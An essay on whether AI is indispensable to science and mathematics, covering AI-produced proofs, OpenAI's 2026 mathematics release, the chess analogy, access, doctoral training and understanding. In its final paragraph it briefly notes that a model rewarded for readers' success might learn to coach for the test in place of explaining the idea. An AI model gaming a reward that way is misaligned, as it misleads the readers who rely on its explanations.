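Whether AI was indispensable for a result depends on what people would have done without it, and by when. The computer's part in the four-colour theorem is a useful comparison because we can easily estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. One step of the 1976 proof deals with arrangements of regions on a map, the largest of which have a ring of 14 regions around them. There are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring, not counting those that differ only by swapping colours. Someone who dealt with one colouring a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 415 days for a single arrangement of this size, and the proof has many. A large team could have done this in principle, but it would have made mistakes, and probably nobody would have paid for it.

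AlphaFold was indispensable in a similar way. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 by experiment in half a century. At about 15,000 structures a year, they would need more than 13,000 years to determine the rest. But a biologist who needs one structure can often still determine it by experiment, and the result is usually more reliable than a prediction.

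People could have produced some recent physics results without AI, but nobody had done the work. In 1983, Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that in a certain simplified universe, hot gas abruptly gives way to a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change in an equivalent theory without gravity, and by 2003 they had listed the calculations needed to determine whether it is abrupt there too. According to 虎嗅网, these were so laborious that nobody finished them in over 20 years. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of copies of Claude had done so, working out each step independently and comparing the answers. The calculations showed that the change is abrupt. Since physicists knew exactly what to calculate, a determined group could presumably have found this out years ago, but AI reduced the labor enough to make the answer worth pursuing.

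In other cases, AI mainly saved time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in the summer. By November they could do it in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was already leading a multiyear project to do the same, so people would probably have done it later without AI.

The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge. The forecasts of a proof in about 2035 allowed for help from AI, so we can't tell from them when people would have found one alone. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, but for a long time mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region near 1. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out all zeros with real part above 7/8. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) quote the number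 theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving this without also proving the hypothesis. The result is some evidence that people would have needed much longer on their own, though people have also surprised themselves before.

The case that science will need AI is much stronger when there is a deadline. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372. If each result would have taken a good mathematician two years, which may be too low for problems that have been open for decades, the total is 744 years of work. The world has enough mathematicians to do that work in a year, but several hundred of them would have to stop all their other work.

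### How human help to chess programs lost its value

Chess players have already been through something similar. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards a person with a program could still beat a program alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against rivals who included grandmasters with their own computers. As programs improved, human help mattered less. It probably stopped adding value some time in the 2010s, though there is no agreed date. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days before each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

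A human partner helps only by overruling the machine at the right moments. Suppose a player is right in three of every ten disagreements with her program. If she overrules it every time, she makes its play worse. She can improve its play if she can tell when she is right, but as the program gets stronger, those moves become rarer and harder to recognise.

If research follows the same course as chess, the partnership between scientists and AI might stay useful for 10 or 20 years, or less at the present rate of progress. But the rules of chess determine what counts as winning, so the human partner never had to choose the goal, whereas Alpöge had to in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Chess is therefore a better guide to the future of proofs and calculations than to how research problems will be chosen.

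### What people still supply

OpenAI's large release of mathematics in October shows what was left for people to do after AI had written the proofs. The company began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had solved more than 100 open problems, a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company wanted outside advice on how to publish the results, so it approached several leading mathematicians about an advisory board. They formed an independent group instead, now known as AGMAI. Its nine members, including Witten and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, take no payment for this work.

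On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. The company told Scientific American that nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The proofs therefore needed very little human labour, but mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were worth asking. Daniel Harlow of MIT told 虎嗅网's readers that in quantum gravity, too, most of the work is deciding what to do, and that he may be 95% finished by the time he can start calculating.

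Somebody also had to work out what the manuscripts meant. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, and promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. Its mathematical advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show which idea made it work or where else that idea could be tried, and other mathematicians need to know both for the proof to be useful to them.

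Scientists are also expected to take responsibility for their papers. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, restates the custom that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and answer for what the paper contains. Authors also usually travel to other universities to explain their work and take questions. Other fields have similar rules. For example, the *Journal of Econometrics* asks authors who used AI to declare that they have reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it.

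Acceptance depends on people too. Sigurðsson explains that arXiv has always relied on reputation, because researchers who posted bad papers knew colleagues would notice. Moderators usually glance at a paper from an established author and let it through. This works less well when a model can write hundreds of papers and has no reputation to lose.

The release is good evidence that AI wasn't sufficient for mathematics in October 2026, but weaker evidence that people will always have this much to do. OpenAI published hundreds of results at once and admits that their presentation needs improvement, so a model could, with more effort, have done some of the work that OpenAI left to mathematicians.

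### Whether these roles will last

Many people expect AI to take over these roles as well. At the physics meeting in March, Matthew Ginsberg defended asking questions as a human skill because language models produce the consensus answer, whereas he argued that physicists do their best work when they depart from it. Chua (2026) reports in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* that Schwartz took nearly the opposite view and predicted that models would surpass human intelligence within five years. But both thought that AI might learn to ask good questions in the next decade.

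Ginsberg's reason already looks weaker. An AI model refuted the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which most specialists had expected to be true, although someone had given the model the question.

AI already does some of the interpreting. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora told a panel in Heidelberg that he can understand a paper very well in five or ten minutes by questioning a good model about it, Musser reports in *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left*. The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also needed AI to digest it. Readers can feel they understand a paper when they don't, so a fairer test would be whether Arora could use its ideas the next day. But there is little reason to think that a model that can find a proof will never be able to explain it.

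Responsibility is different because it depends less on ability. A model can't lose its job or its reputation over a false theorem. Universities and journals could decide that the company behind the model is responsible for its results, or that nobody needs to be once Lean has verified a proof. Either decision would end this human role, even if AI didn't improve. A journal could also keep requiring a human author long after AI had surpassed every human mathematician.

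### What universities and funders pay for

The blogger behind 4gravitons extends this reasoning to theoretical physicists' jobs, asking who would lose one if Anthropic could reliably produce papers that physicists like as much as Witten's, for the same reasons. Witten wouldn't, because he is retired. Universities probably wouldn't cut posts directly either, because they have separate funds for staff and equipment rather than a single budget to spend on as much research as possible. They also like to hire people who can win grants, which an AI can't apply for.

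Physicists might instead hand most of their own work to AI. The blogger expects this to happen unevenly, since some subfields would reward it and others would ban it. Wealthy enthusiasts might also pay for AI physicists, and one foundation is already trying to build one, but such an AI would probably work on topics its sponsors had heard of. In each case, the timing depends on what people value as well as on what AI can do. People who already want to cut research budgets could also use AI as a reason today, whether or not it can do the work.

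This is convincing for the next few years. Over a longer period, its weakest part is the argument from separate budgets, because governments can move money between them. It also applies better to some fields than others. A drug company employs chemists to find drugs that work, and would have little reason to keep them if AI could find those drugs without them. Pure mathematics may be more like chess, where a phone can beat the world champion but sponsors and spectators still pay for human play because they care about it for its own sake.

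It is uncertain whether taxpayers feel the same about mathematicians. Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa warned in Heidelberg that public support for mathematics is already tenuous and may not survive automation. Particle physicists on another Heidelberg panel were more positive. Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that jobs had not yet disappeared in his field and that AI had brought in new investment.

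### Models that outsiders can't use

If scientists come to need AI, they will depend on the few companies that build the best models, and those companies use their models before anyone else can. AGMAI warned that this could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", and asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it has to keep evaluating such models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields. It says it is working to release this model responsibly.

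The main obstacle is access to the model, not its price. OpenAI estimates that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Most departments could pay that for a famous problem, but nobody would sell them the model. For 15 days, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 problems but not which ones, so any of them could have been working on a problem that was already solved. 虎嗅网 reports that when the papers came out, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said they had practically flattened his area of research.

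Releasing the model would help, but by then the company would have a newer one. Suppose outsiders always get a model six months after its makers do. A six-month lead hardly mattered when a hard problem took ten years to solve, but when the model needs only three hours, the company can try every well-known problem before outsiders get the model.

Some mathematicians outside the leading departments nevertheless welcome AI. An anonymous mathematician in the United States argues in *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that opportunities in the subject are already deeply unequal, and that unequal access to training produces real differences in skill. AI might give people some of the training they missed. Raju's *TheoPhysEval* (2026) lends this some support. Its problems would take experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer than they take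 a leading expert, so an AI's answer is worth most to a physicist who has no leading expert to ask. The AI agents also did almost as well without web search or background papers, which should help people whose libraries can't afford many journals.

In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), the mathematician Alice Barbora Tumpach also welcomes the change, though she has no professional AI account. She wants each paper to disclose the resources its author had, and lists her own, including a temporary position and a competitive scholarship. Such disclosures would let a hiring committee tell whether a candidate's work was stronger because of better ideas or because of a better AI subscription. AGMAI also asked the laboratories to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, but only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with their prompts.

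AI may therefore narrow the gap between well-connected and isolated researchers but widen the one between AI companies and everyone else. The second gap could cause more trouble, because a university can hire a good mathematician from a rival but can't buy a model that its owner won't sell.

### Fewer doctoral students

Suvrat Raju, who built TheoPhysEval, is taking no new doctoral students for now, according to 虎嗅网. Professors who make this choice can reduce the number of physicists without any university or government deciding to. Supervisors used to give second-year students calculations that took months. If AI can do such a calculation in an afternoon for a few dollars, the supervisor no longer needs a student to get the answer, and the student may not see the point of doing it.

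A moderate fall in the number of doctoral students wouldn't leave a field without professors. Suppose a field has 1,000 professors and each works for 30 years, so about 33 posts open up a year. If 200 people finish a doctorate in the field each year, there are about six candidates for every post, and halving admissions would still leave three.

The greater worry is that the remaining students would not develop the intuition and judgement that physicists have gained from doing long calculations. Schwartz could catch Claude's wrong formula partly because he knew how to do the whole calculation himself. Someone who had never done one might have published it. In a poll in Heidelberg, audience members also worried that students who rely on AI are failing to acquire core skills, though the poll is not evidence that this is happening.

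A common reply is that people can learn from AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Physics Professors Are Using AI Models as Physics Tutors* repeats the point that chess grandmasters are better than their predecessors partly because computers taught them things no human had known. This is more encouraging for calculation, where a student can try a step and find out at once whether it was right, than for judgement. A chess program can score any move within seconds, so a young player gets thousands of corrections a month, but nobody can score a student's choice of thesis topic that way. Students may even get less practice at choosing if AI finishes every project before they have spent time on its difficulties.

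If AI does the calculations, physicists might also have more time for thought experiments and for work in larger teams, as 虎嗅网 suggests. The Harvard summit urged universities and funders to prioritize training and funding for students and young mathematicians. Neither would automatically replace the old apprenticeship, but a supervisor could still assign calculations for practice, much as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators.

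### Results that nobody understands

Schwartz told the meeting in March that people may be no more able to understand a theory of everything than cats are to understand chess. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, he recalls arguing in 2022 that transferring understanding between artificial and biological intelligence would become a fundamental challenge. Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist in London, predicted in Heidelberg that mathematicians would become "priests to oracles". He was fairly content with that, and said he wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether it came from God, an oracle or Terence Tao. He has since seen one, though at first hardly anyone could read it.

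Mathematicians have faced a similar situation with the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof took many people many years and fills tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. In November, the start-up Axiom Math announced that AI had translated the whole proof into Lean. In the process, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In this case, AI made a result more trustworthy even though no single person understood all of it, while dozens of mathematicians had already understood parts.

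When AI writes a proof, there may be nobody who understands any part of it. A team that used Claude on the Yang–Mills problem admitted that the only way to read such a manuscript was with AI. How much this matters depends on what people want from the result. An engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will stand can rely on a sound calculation that nobody has read. AGMAI holds that human understanding of mathematics remains paramount, and on that view most of the work remains if nobody has read the proof.

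The comparison to cats may be too gloomy. People can often follow a good explanation of why a result is true, even though they can't follow 17 million lines of code, and the shorter version of the Riemann proof is already a start. Laboratories could also train models to explain by giving readers a model's explanation, asking them to solve a related problem, and rewarding the model according to how many succeed. This would be slower and noisier than checking a proof with Lean, and a model might learn to coach readers for the problem instead of explaining the idea. But each score would take hours, while a drug trial takes years.
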